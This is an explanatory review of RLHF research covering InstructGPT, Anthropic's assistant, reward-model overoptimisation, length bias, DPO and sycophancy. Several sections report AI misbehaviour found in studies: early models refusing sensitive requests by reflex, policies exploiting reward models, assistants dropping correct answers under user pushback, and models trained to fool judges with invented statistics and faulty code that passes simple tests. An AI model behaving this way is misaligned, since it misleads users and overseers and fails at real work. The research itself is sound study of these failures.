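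Ouyang and colleagues chose these prompts to illustrate the behaviour and didn't measure how common it was. They noted that InstructGPT often replied in English to instructions in other languages, and that GPT-3 answered the programming question about half the time. GPT-3 could already write French and read code, and it could do both kinds of task with careful prompting. The habit of treating the prompt as a request seems to be what spread to these tasks.

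### What it still got wrong

InstructGPT could accept a false premise in a question. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, including that a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state, and then added that no hard scientific evidence supported them. The researchers suspected that the training data contained too few prompts with false premises.

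It also hedged when the answer was obvious. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed factors such as the pumpkin's material. The feedback itself probably caused this. The researchers had told contractors to reward humility about what a model knows, so the contractors may have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model would have learned to favour them too.

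InstructGPT also had trouble with requests that set several conditions, such as one for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. The section on instruction following in reasoning models covers how well later models handle such requests. Ouyang and colleagues thought InstructGPT's greatest limitation was that it usually followed instructions even when the result could hurt someone. They left refusals for future work, partly because text that is harmful in one setting can be useful in another, such as training a filter to detect abuse.

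### Anthropic's assistant

A month later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described a similar project at Anthropic that did train for harmlessness. The largest model had 52 billion parameters. The researchers skipped the stage in which a model imitates answers written by contractors, and mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

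The crowdworkers talked with the model and saw two possible replies at each turn. In one set of conversations they asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the other they acted as a red team, trying to provoke bad behaviour, and chose the more harmful reply to push the conversation further. The researchers collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

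For about five weeks they also retrained roughly once a week. Each time, they collected crowdworkers' comparisons of answers from the newest models, added these to the data, and trained a new reward model and new policies. They did this to train the reward model on better answers than the early models could produce. To test whether it helped, they trained two models on equal amounts of data, one with comparisons from the original model only and the other with an even mixture of early and later ones. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second. But as the answers improved, they became harder to tell apart, and the final reward model was 74% accurate on the earliest data but 67% accurate on the latest.

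Crowdworkers preferred the finished assistant's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues advised caution about this figure because many of the writers' prompts were easy questions that a model should handle well.

### Helpful or harmless

The goals of helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained only on harmlessness did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful reply, and one trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful one. Larger reward models were better at learning both goals together. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times its normal weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model and by 1.5% in the largest.

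Earlier in the project, many of the trained policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. They recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

Bai and colleagues traced this to how they had collected the data. A model can score very well on harmlessness by writing "I can't answer that", which is easy to learn. A better reply would explain what was wrong with the request and perhaps talk the person out of it. The reward model saw few such replies because the crowdworkers had picked the worse answer at every turn, which steered conversations away from good replies. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help reduced the problem. For future work, the researchers recommended asking people to choose the best response to a harmful request.

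InstructGPT complied too readily, while Anthropic's early models refused too often. Both had learned the behavior that their human raters were asked to reward.

### A bonus instead of a tax

Bai and colleagues found that RLHF lowered scores on standard language tests, an effect known as an alignment tax, only in models below about 10 billion parameters. At 13 and 52 billion, RLHF raised scores when the prompt contained no worked examples, which the researchers called an "alignment bonus", and left scores about the same when the prompt contained some.

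This is hard to reconcile with InstructGPT, whose 175-billion-parameter version lost ability until the researchers added pretraining text. The choice of tests explains some of the difference, because Anthropic's main results didn't include DROP, SQuADv2 or translation, where InstructGPT lost most. But on HellaSwag, which both teams used, plain RLHF lowered the score of OpenAI's largest model and raised the scores of Anthropic's large models. The KL penalty probably doesn't explain this, since Anthropic's was so weak that the researchers thought it might be unnecessary. The teams also used different starting models, feedback and reward models, and neither isolated the cause. Together, the results show that RLHF can avoid the tax, but not that a larger model is enough to avoid it.

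Anthropic also measured the generalisation that OpenAI had only illustrated. The researchers took models fine-tuned on Python code and gave them the usual RLHF training, which included almost no code. The larger models then solved more programming problems. The gain was modest, however, and the original code model did slightly better than the RLHF version when given a good prompt. RLHF also didn't help when the prompt included buggy code, although a helpful assistant would ideally write correct code anyway.

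### Whose preferences

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so for roughly a quarter of comparisons, the preference the reward model learned depended on which contractor judged them. Most comparisons received only one contractor's judgment because collecting more would have cost too much.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged how narrow this group was. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. The researchers also influenced the results by writing the contractors' instructions and settling hard cases in a chat room. OpenAI's customers influenced them too, by supplying the prompts. Most of those customers had come off a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees and their contacts.

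The researchers didn't argue that any of these people were the right source of preferences. They wrote that nobody can train a system that matches everyone's preferences at once, and that following the average judge may be wrong, for example when a text mainly affects a minority group. They suggested building models that different groups could adapt to their own values, but noted that somebody would still have to decide which groups to include.

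Anthropic's judges were also a narrow group, mostly workers in the United States, and at one stage about 20 of them had produced some 80% of the data. The researchers had selected them for writing well and holding interesting conversations, without checking whether they agreed about which replies were better. Researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with 77% in the summarising work of Stiennon and colleagues. Carelessness may explain some of the gap, since the crowdworkers often preferred replies with broken web links. Bai and colleagues proposed that an independent organisation with legal and ethical expertise should collect such data, so that private companies wouldn't settle these questions alone.

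### When judges disagree

Standard reward modelling treats disagreement between judges as noise. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested that assumption on two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Judges disagreed on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, leaving out cases where the differences were slight. In the samples of disagreements that the researchers classified by hand, overlooked errors played a part in 14% and 24%. Length was a more common cause, at 38% and 44%. In one example, two models were asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one wrote 356 words while the other wrote 53.

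The reward models' scores mostly didn't reflect these splits. One model, trained on combined judgements to predict scores on a five-point scale, put the two answers 1.57 points apart when the judges agreed and still put them 1.34 points apart when judges had strong preferences in opposite directions. Zhang and colleagues were better able to tell pairs that divided the judges from pairs they agreed on by using a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer.

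Reinforcement learning can then make a model almost always give the answer that only a modest majority of judges prefer. Suppose 60% of judges prefer answer A to answer B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's reward is about 0.4 higher than B's. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, and ignoring the pretraining term, the formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of A over B by several hundred million. Real training stops well short of that policy but moves towards it, so the answer that 40% of judges preferred becomes rarer as training continues.

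Sometimes people find more than one answer acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. For 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two answers each won majority approval. The researchers attribute this to different cultural and historical outlooks. For example, Malaysia's independence can be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. But the 79% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting answers at random at that rate would produce the same result for about 80% of prompts. The participants' written reasons support the cultural explanation better than this figure does.

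*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared reward models' scores with survey answers and found that the models also consistently favoured the opinions of certain social groups. How well the scores matched people's opinions overall depended mainly on the reward model used. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), which used 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people, found that the trained model's behaviour depended on who the raters were and on technical choices such as the rating scale and how disagreement was handled. Hiring a more varied group of raters therefore isn't enough if the training method averages away their differences.

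Some researchers have tried to change the mix of raters. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) selects or weights raters so that they resemble the population, much as a citizens' assembly does. Another approach is to make a model's answers vary as people's values do, but *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that few papers have attempted it. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) instead replaced crowdworkers' judgements of harmlessness with written principles. Someone still has to choose the principles, but writing them down makes the chosen values easier to inspect. Developers later extended this approach to reasoning models.

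Training on checkable answers (RLVR) doesn't help with this problem and may make it worse. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) tested whether models could predict how people's judgements would divide. When opinions varied widely, RLVR-style reasoning made the predictions significantly worse. Models trained with RLVR were better at naming the majority's answer than at estimating how many people would reject it.

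## 2022 to 2024: what happens when a reward model is optimised too hard

A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so its scores only approximate people's preferences. Overoptimisation means raising the score past the point where real quality starts to fall. Researchers saw signs of it in the first summarisation models. Between 2022 and 2024 they studied how soon it sets in, what delays it, and whether training without a separate reward model avoids it.

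### The first curve

Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarising policies against an early version of their reward model, each with a different KL penalty. Labelers then compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, the reward model predicted further improvement, but labelers liked the summaries less, and eventually higher scores corresponded to worse summaries.

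One heavily optimised policy wrote formulaic summaries that still gave the rough gist of each post. Its summary of a post about a broken fridge began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???", followed by swearing and begging for help. Its summaries of posts about gymnastics and unemployment followed much the same pattern.

Another test in the project may help explain why the policy begged. The researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of summaries of embarrassing stories whose writers weren't asking for advice. A reward model with 1.3 billion parameters scored the version with the pointless question higher about two times in three, while one with 6.7 billion did so about one time in four. The begging policy had been trained against a reward model of the smaller size.

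The researchers also selected summaries by ROUGE, a formula that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than it did with the reward models. Overoptimisation can therefore happen even when the score isn't learned from human judgements.

### A large model in place of people

Measuring this precisely with human judges would cost a great deal. The differences in quality are often small, so each point on a curve needs many judgements, and finding out what changes the curve takes many curves. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the judges with a model:

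1. A "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT, compared 100,000 pairs of answers and always chose the one it scored higher.
2. Smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict those choices.
3. The researchers optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy, and scored its answers with the gold model.

This experiment defines true quality as the gold score, so the researchers could measure it as often as they liked. But the experiment captures only the proxy's errors in imitating the gold model, not the further gap between what human judges choose and what they want.

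### Measuring the distance

The researchers optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning with PPO and by best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers to a prompt and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. This does not change the model's parameters, but the chosen answers still differ from the model's usual ones, and their KL divergence from the starting model depends only on n.

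To see why, rank all the answers the starting model might give by their proxy score, and let u be the share that score below a particular answer. For one random answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its probability density is n × uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density over the chosen answers:

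KL = log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u)

The average of log u for the best of n is −1/n, which gives:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, the KL divergence is log 16 − 15/16, or about 1.84. It rises to only 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers and 10 for the best of 60,000.

### Where the curves peak

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence. They set the starting model's average score to zero and found that two formulas fitted the results:

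- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how much real improvement the optimisation brings, and β how much overoptimisation lowers the score. Both depend on the method and the reward model.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. Substituting these distances into the formulas gives the height of each peak.

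| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/4β | β × exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | α/β, twice the peak distance | exp(α/β), about 2.7 times the peak distance |

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. Picking from more answers than that lowers the gold score.

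The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results of new experiments up to n = 60,000 well. This is stronger evidence for the formula than fitting a curve to results they already had. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite, but it predicted later results better than the alternatives they tried.

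The curves show averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less regular. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers from the policy, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, the top answer was a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score than the sponge but a much lower gold score. By 30,000 answers, the proxy's top choice was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge.

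### Why real quality falls

Gao and colleagues attribute the curves' shape to two effects. The first is ordinary noise. If the proxy score is quality plus a random error, choosing high scores also favours errors that happen to be positive. When quality and error are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in quality. But such noise only slows the improvement, because expected quality still rises with the score.

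Optimising a language model too hard against a reward model can make its answers worse. The language model starts to produce answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, and the patterns the reward model learned may not hold for them. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length when the answers are already far too long.

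A developer who watches only the proxy score would see steady progress even after the gold score has peaked. Bai and colleagues found that the reward in their training rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the gain required about four times the divergence. Gao and colleagues found that their proxy scores also rose almost linearly with this square root, even where the gold score was falling.

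### What moves the peak

In reinforcement learning, larger proxy reward models made quality peak later and higher, because β fell smoothly with size while α stayed about the same.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer than that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons didn't improve them, but training once on 8,000 different ones did.

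A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started out better and gained less from the optimisation. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, although a larger policy might have been expected to exploit the proxy's errors sooner. The researchers tried only these two sizes, which isn't enough to show that the policy's ability doesn't matter. They also warned that more capable models might deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs couldn't do.

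The widely used KL penalty raised the proxy score the policy reached at a given KL divergence but did not change the gold score. It made the policy stop earlier on the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, much as ending training early would. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, the penalty is useful only when the developer knows roughly where the gold score peaks.

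KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n did for the same improvement. The two methods looked much more alike when compared by proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

### A test on newer models

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one and tested it on newer models. In their mathematical model, two limits apply to the gain in true reward:

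- it can't exceed σ√(2K), where K is the KL divergence and σ is the spread of the true rewards
- it can't exceed σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt

The first limit contains the same square root that earlier experiments found. The second means that moving further from the starting model eventually stops helping unless the developer collects more comparisons. The researchers conclude that the KL divergence a developer allows should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

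For the test, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from those labels. The peak gold score grew in line with the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. Log M without the square root explained 99.0% for that proxy but fitted the larger ones significantly worse. The pattern also held when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

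Both formulas imply steeply diminishing returns. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of log M, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would increase the gain by only 41%. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and a mathematical approximation of reinforcement learning, without training a policy or using human judges, so the result still needs testing in real RLHF.

### Length

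Length is the clearest case of a feature that reward models overvalue. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with RLHF on three sets of preferences. They then grouped the answers by length to separate the reward gained by writing better answers from the reward gained by writing longer ones.

| | WebGPT: general questions | Stack Exchange: technical questions | RLCD: conversations |
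|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the preferences | People | Upvotes | A model prompted to write better and worse replies |
| Average tokens before and after RLHF | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the SFT model, normal RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the SFT model, rewarding only length | 56% | 59% | 64% |

For the last row, the researchers replaced the reward model with a reward that depended only on how close the policy's answer came to a target length. This worked about as well as the reward model in all three settings.

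OpenAI models judged these comparisons in place of people and may themselves favour long answers, but that bias can't fully explain the win rates. When the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the SFT model, the results on WebGPT and RLCD were longer than those from length-only training but won just 48% and 52% of comparisons. Length-only training without a KL penalty also did worse on those two datasets. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. Some of the improvement may therefore be real, but the learned reward model seems to have added little to it.

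The data had a fairly mild bias towards longer answers, which won 56% of the WebGPT comparisons, 60% on Stack Exchange and 63% in RLCD. Yet the correlation between length and the reward model's score was between 0.55 and 0.72. The researchers found that the reward models learned very little from most comparisons, and that length usually predicted the winner in the few that were easy for the models.

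No remedy worked on every dataset. A stronger KL penalty cut the average WebGPT answer to 120 tokens, but the judges preferred it to the normal RLHF answer only 45% of the time. Balancing the training data, so that long and short answers won equally often, worked well on Stack Exchange, where answers shrank to an average of 148 tokens and beat normal RLHF answers 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the same step left the reward model barely better than chance, and on RLCD the reward model still favoured longer answers.

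### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) might seem to avoid the problem, because it has no separate reward model to exploit. Instead, it scores an answer by how much likelier training has made it, as β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where β is again the strength of the KL penalty. Putting this score into the usual loss for a reward model gives:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(winner)/π₀(winner)) − β log(π(loser)/π₀(loser)))

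σ is again the logistic function. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the preferred answer four times as likely and the rejected answer a quarter as likely. Their scores are about 0.14 and −0.14, so the policy predicts that a person will choose the preferred answer 57% of the time. For it to predict 73%, training would have to raise the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by a factor of about 22,000.

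Training on this loss requires only the existing comparisons, without new answers from the policy or reinforcement learning. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), this makes training much simpler and more stable.

When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, they noticed a slight fall in performance late in one run and asked whether it was overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a follow-up by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), suggests that it was. The researchers trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human-written ones. As the models moved further from their starting point, quality rose and then fell. With a weak KL constraint, it often peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the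 data.

The curve Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, although a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, overoptimised almost at once. The largest, with 6.9 billion, showed little or no decline with IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the two scores instead of pushing them ever further apart. Correcting for length didn't remove the decline, so length wasn't the only weakness being exploited.

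The researchers explain why with a prompt that has three possible answers. Suppose one person prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has judged the third. If the starting model gives all three equal probability, the loss is lowest when the policy gives the first two equal probability. A policy can do this by giving each of them half the probability, or by giving nearly all of it to the third and splitting the rest equally, and the comparisons provide no basis for preferring either policy.

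Real prompts have far more possible answers than anyone could compare. In a small artificial task, all three methods moved substantial probability to answers missing from the data, while the answers in the data became less likely. A reward model can also misjudge unfamiliar answers, but in DPO the mistake directly affects the policy. Developers also can't easily tell when to stop training, because among models of the same size, the accuracy of a policy's scores in predicting people's choices had no visible relation to the quality of its answers.

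### Ensembles and fresh comparisons

One remedy is to train several reward models and give less credit to answers whose scores vary widely between them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and taking the average minus a penalty for how much the scores differ. An ensemble almost always beat a single reward model. With best-of-n, the last two methods showed no overoptimisation, while the plain average did when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With PPO, the last two methods reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it completely.

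Running several large reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces this by using a single network that produces three scores from separate final layers. With one ordinary reward model, the gold score rose and then fell during training, as usual. The shared network largely prevented the fall and did about as well as three full reward models.

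These results come from experiments that used a gold model instead of human judges, and ensembles probably help less with real people. Separate reward models make different random mistakes, which show up as differences between their scores. But if human preference data has trained all of them to favour longer answers, they will all give a bloated answer a high score, and comparing the scores won't reveal the mistake.

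The other main remedy is to collect fresh comparisons of the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model, as Bai and colleagues did about once a week. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. If the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, then every round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Adding up the k rounds gives:

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

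Using k rounds of retraining instead of one adds βd log k, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from ten to twenty. This estimate assumes that α and β are constant across rounds, and Gao and colleagues expected it to fail when the rounds become very short. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation but brings smaller gains each time. Fresh comparisons include the strange answers that the reward model has begun to score highly, so retraining on them corrects mistakes that people can see.

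### Which problems are fundamental

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) sorted the method's known problems into three main groups: problems with the feedback, the reward model and the policy. They called a problem tractable if better RLHF could solve it, and fundamental if fully solving it would take a method other than RLHF.

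| Group | Fundamental | Examples of tractable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | People can't judge difficult tasks well; people can be misled; good feedback costs more; more informative kinds of feedback take more effort | Careless, biased or malicious judges |
| Reward model | A reward function can't easily express one person's values; a single one can't represent a diverse society; reward models can learn the wrong lesson from correct labels; optimising an imperfect reward leads to reward hacking | Reward models are hard to evaluate |
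| Policy | A policy can fail in new situations even if every reward was correct; optimal agents tend to seek power | Less varied answers; vulnerability to deliberate attacks |

Some of the fundamental problems would remain even if judges were careful and honest. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. Comparisons also don't record how much better one option is than the other. Suppose option A is always worth 1 to a judge, while option B is worth 10, but the judge notices B's value only 40% of the time and otherwise sees it as worthless. The judge chooses A in 60% of comparisons, even though the value the judge sees in B averages 4.

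Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter judges, appears in several places in the catalogue. Casper and colleagues thought RLHF could make it worse but were unsure how much of it RLHF caused.

The evidence for the fundamental problems varies. Gao and colleagues had measured what happens when a policy optimises an imperfect reward. The claim about power-seeking rests mostly on theory about optimal agents, and trained language models are not optimal. Casper and colleagues also argue that a chatbot could earn more reward by steering people away from difficult topics.

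Casper and colleagues also acknowledged that the line between tractable and fundamental problems is not sharp. For example, larger reward models, more comparisons, ensembles and retraining all delay overoptimisation, and a developer who stops in time may never see quality fall. Overoptimisation still counts as fundamental on their definition, because these measures leave the reward imperfect and a strong enough optimiser can continue past the point where quality peaks. They therefore recommended combining RLHF with safety measures that fail for different reasons. They expected such measures to be hard to find, since many of RLHF's problems also affect other ways of training AI.

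## Since 2022: models that learn to please their human judges

Retraining a reward model on new comparisons can't correct the human judges' mistakes, and a policy can learn to exploit those mistakes. The best-known result is sycophancy, in which a model tells people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Training on human approval can also make a model's wrong answers more convincing to people who have no opinion on the question.

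### Agreeing with the user

Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) ran an early large-scale test of whether models fit their answers to a user's views, in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. Language models wrote the test prompts. In each prompt, a user described their views on politics, philosophy or AI research, then asked a multiple-choice question on the same subject. The models being tested tended to choose the answer that matched the user's views.

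Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on more ordinary requests. When users asked for comments on an argument, a poem or a maths solution, the assistants were more positive if the user claimed to like the text and more negative if the user claimed to dislike it. When users hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. Llama 2 was affected the most and GPT-4 the least. When users attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, assistants that knew the right one often repeated the mistake, for example by discussing John Donne's "Song" as the work of Sylvia Plath.

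In the fourth test, the user responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" GPT-4 had correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020, but then apologised and switched to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

### What the preference data reward

All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues looked for the cause in the feedback itself. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user. They then fitted a formula for people's choices:

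P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer A shows more of a feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal, and each α is the weight people give that feature. The formula predicted 71.3% of choices that weren't used to fit it, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. Truthfulness also made people more likely to choose an answer. No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

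A six-point bias is small, but reinforcement learning can amplify it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that the best policy agrees with a false belief more often than the starting model does if and only if the average of exp(r/β) is higher for answers that agree with the belief than for answers that correct it. Here r is the reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty.

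If judges choose agreement over correction 56% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model gives agreement a score 0.24 higher. If every agreeing answer outscores every correcting one by that amount and β is 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(2.4), or about 11. A model that endorsed false beliefs 20% of the time before training would then do so 73% of the time, but one that started at 0.1% would reach only about 1%. The result therefore depends heavily on how the starting model behaves.

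Shapira and colleagues tested how common such a bias is by generating 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many prompts that contained a user's mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Best-of-n sampling made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest. Optimisation can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, which may explain why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results with the reward model for Claude 2. Reinforcement learning made the model give more biased feedback and repeat users' mistakes more often, but best-of-n sampling made it less likely to repeat those mistakes or adopt users' wrong answers.

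Sharma and colleagues also tested whether judges prefer a convincing falsehood to a correction. They collected 266 common misconceptions and, for each, compared a reply that agreed with the user against replies that corrected them. To make the agreeing replies persuasive, they used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts. The Claude 2 reward model preferred agreement to a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure probably overstates the preference for agreement, because only the agreeing reply in each of these pairs gave an explanation. The reward model usually preferred corrections that also explained the user's mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred agreement 45% of the time.

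Crowdworkers also usually preferred the corrections that came with explanations, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the misconceptions themselves and couldn't look anything up, so their mistakes came from being unable to tell which reply was true.

### What was there before RLHF

Researchers have disagreed about whether RLHF causes sycophancy. Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor reduced this tendency. The writer nostalgebraist repeated one of their tests on OpenAI's base models in 2023 and found little or no sycophancy.

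In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) explain much of the disagreement by separating two behaviours. They tested 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from base models to finished assistants. In one test, a claim such as "I think the answer is B" came before the question. Every base model already moved towards the claimed answer, which makes sense for a model trained on web text, where an answer someone has just stated is often the one that follows. A professor's claim moved each base model further than one from a stranger who was usually wrong, and training after pretraining mostly preserved this ranking of sources.

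In the other test, the user objected after the model had answered correctly. The base models mostly kept their answers. The finished assistants gave up more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly and 6–52% of those they held most firmly. When the user also named a wrong answer, the assistants adopted it in 61–100% of cases.

Models therefore seem to learn to give in to objections during later training, but not only from training on preferences. In the Tülu 3 family, the version trained only by SFT gave in most often, and DPO then reduced the problem. In the OLMo 2 family, the problem grew at every stage. The example conversations used in SFT can evidently teach a model to give in before any preference training.

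Yao and colleagues also show why counting changed answers can mislead. Suppose a correct answer leads a wrong one by 1 in log-odds in the base model and by 3 in the finished assistant. A claim that shifts the log-odds by 2 toward the wrong answer changes the base model's answer but not the assistant's, although it influences both equally. Later training strengthened all the models' preference for their own answers, including the wrong ones. A low rate of changed answers can therefore reflect this stronger preference rather than less influence from the claim.

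### Wrong answers that convince

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied judges who had no prior opinion for a model to flatter. In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 judges, all native English speakers experienced in this kind of reading, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. Judges earned more for correct judgements.

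The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the reading task they tried two reward models, one based on general preferences from the website Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming they had too little human data to train a reward model. They had noticed that the students mostly wrote a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests of each problem.

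| | Reading, general preferences | Reading, judgements of arguments | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in how often judges approved | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Judgements that were wrong, before → after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that judges accepted, before → after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training than before. With the second reward model, the judges did worse than chance. They took at least as much care as before, using the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

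Before training, the reading model often argued for one answer and then drifted to the other, or invented evidence that made no sense. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was plausible. On a question about open-access journals, it supported the wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, which a judge cited as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that had fewer separate functions and was harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. Its faulty programs could pass all of those tests, even though the students wrote the tests only after training had ended.

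Flattery depends on what the user believes, so a user can often avoid it by leaving their opinion out of the question. That doesn't help here, because the model exploits the judge's limited time and the shortcuts that careful people use to check work. A developer who reads a few sample answers can be misled in the same way.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true labels, using the full set of tests for programs. Correctness improved, and the models' mistakes misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem. Giving the people who supply the training data more time may not be enough, because the judgements used to train the second reward model had no time limit. The programming result is also a warning about RLVR, because the reward came from a program that ran tests, and two easy tests were enough to teach the model to write incorrect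 code that looked right.

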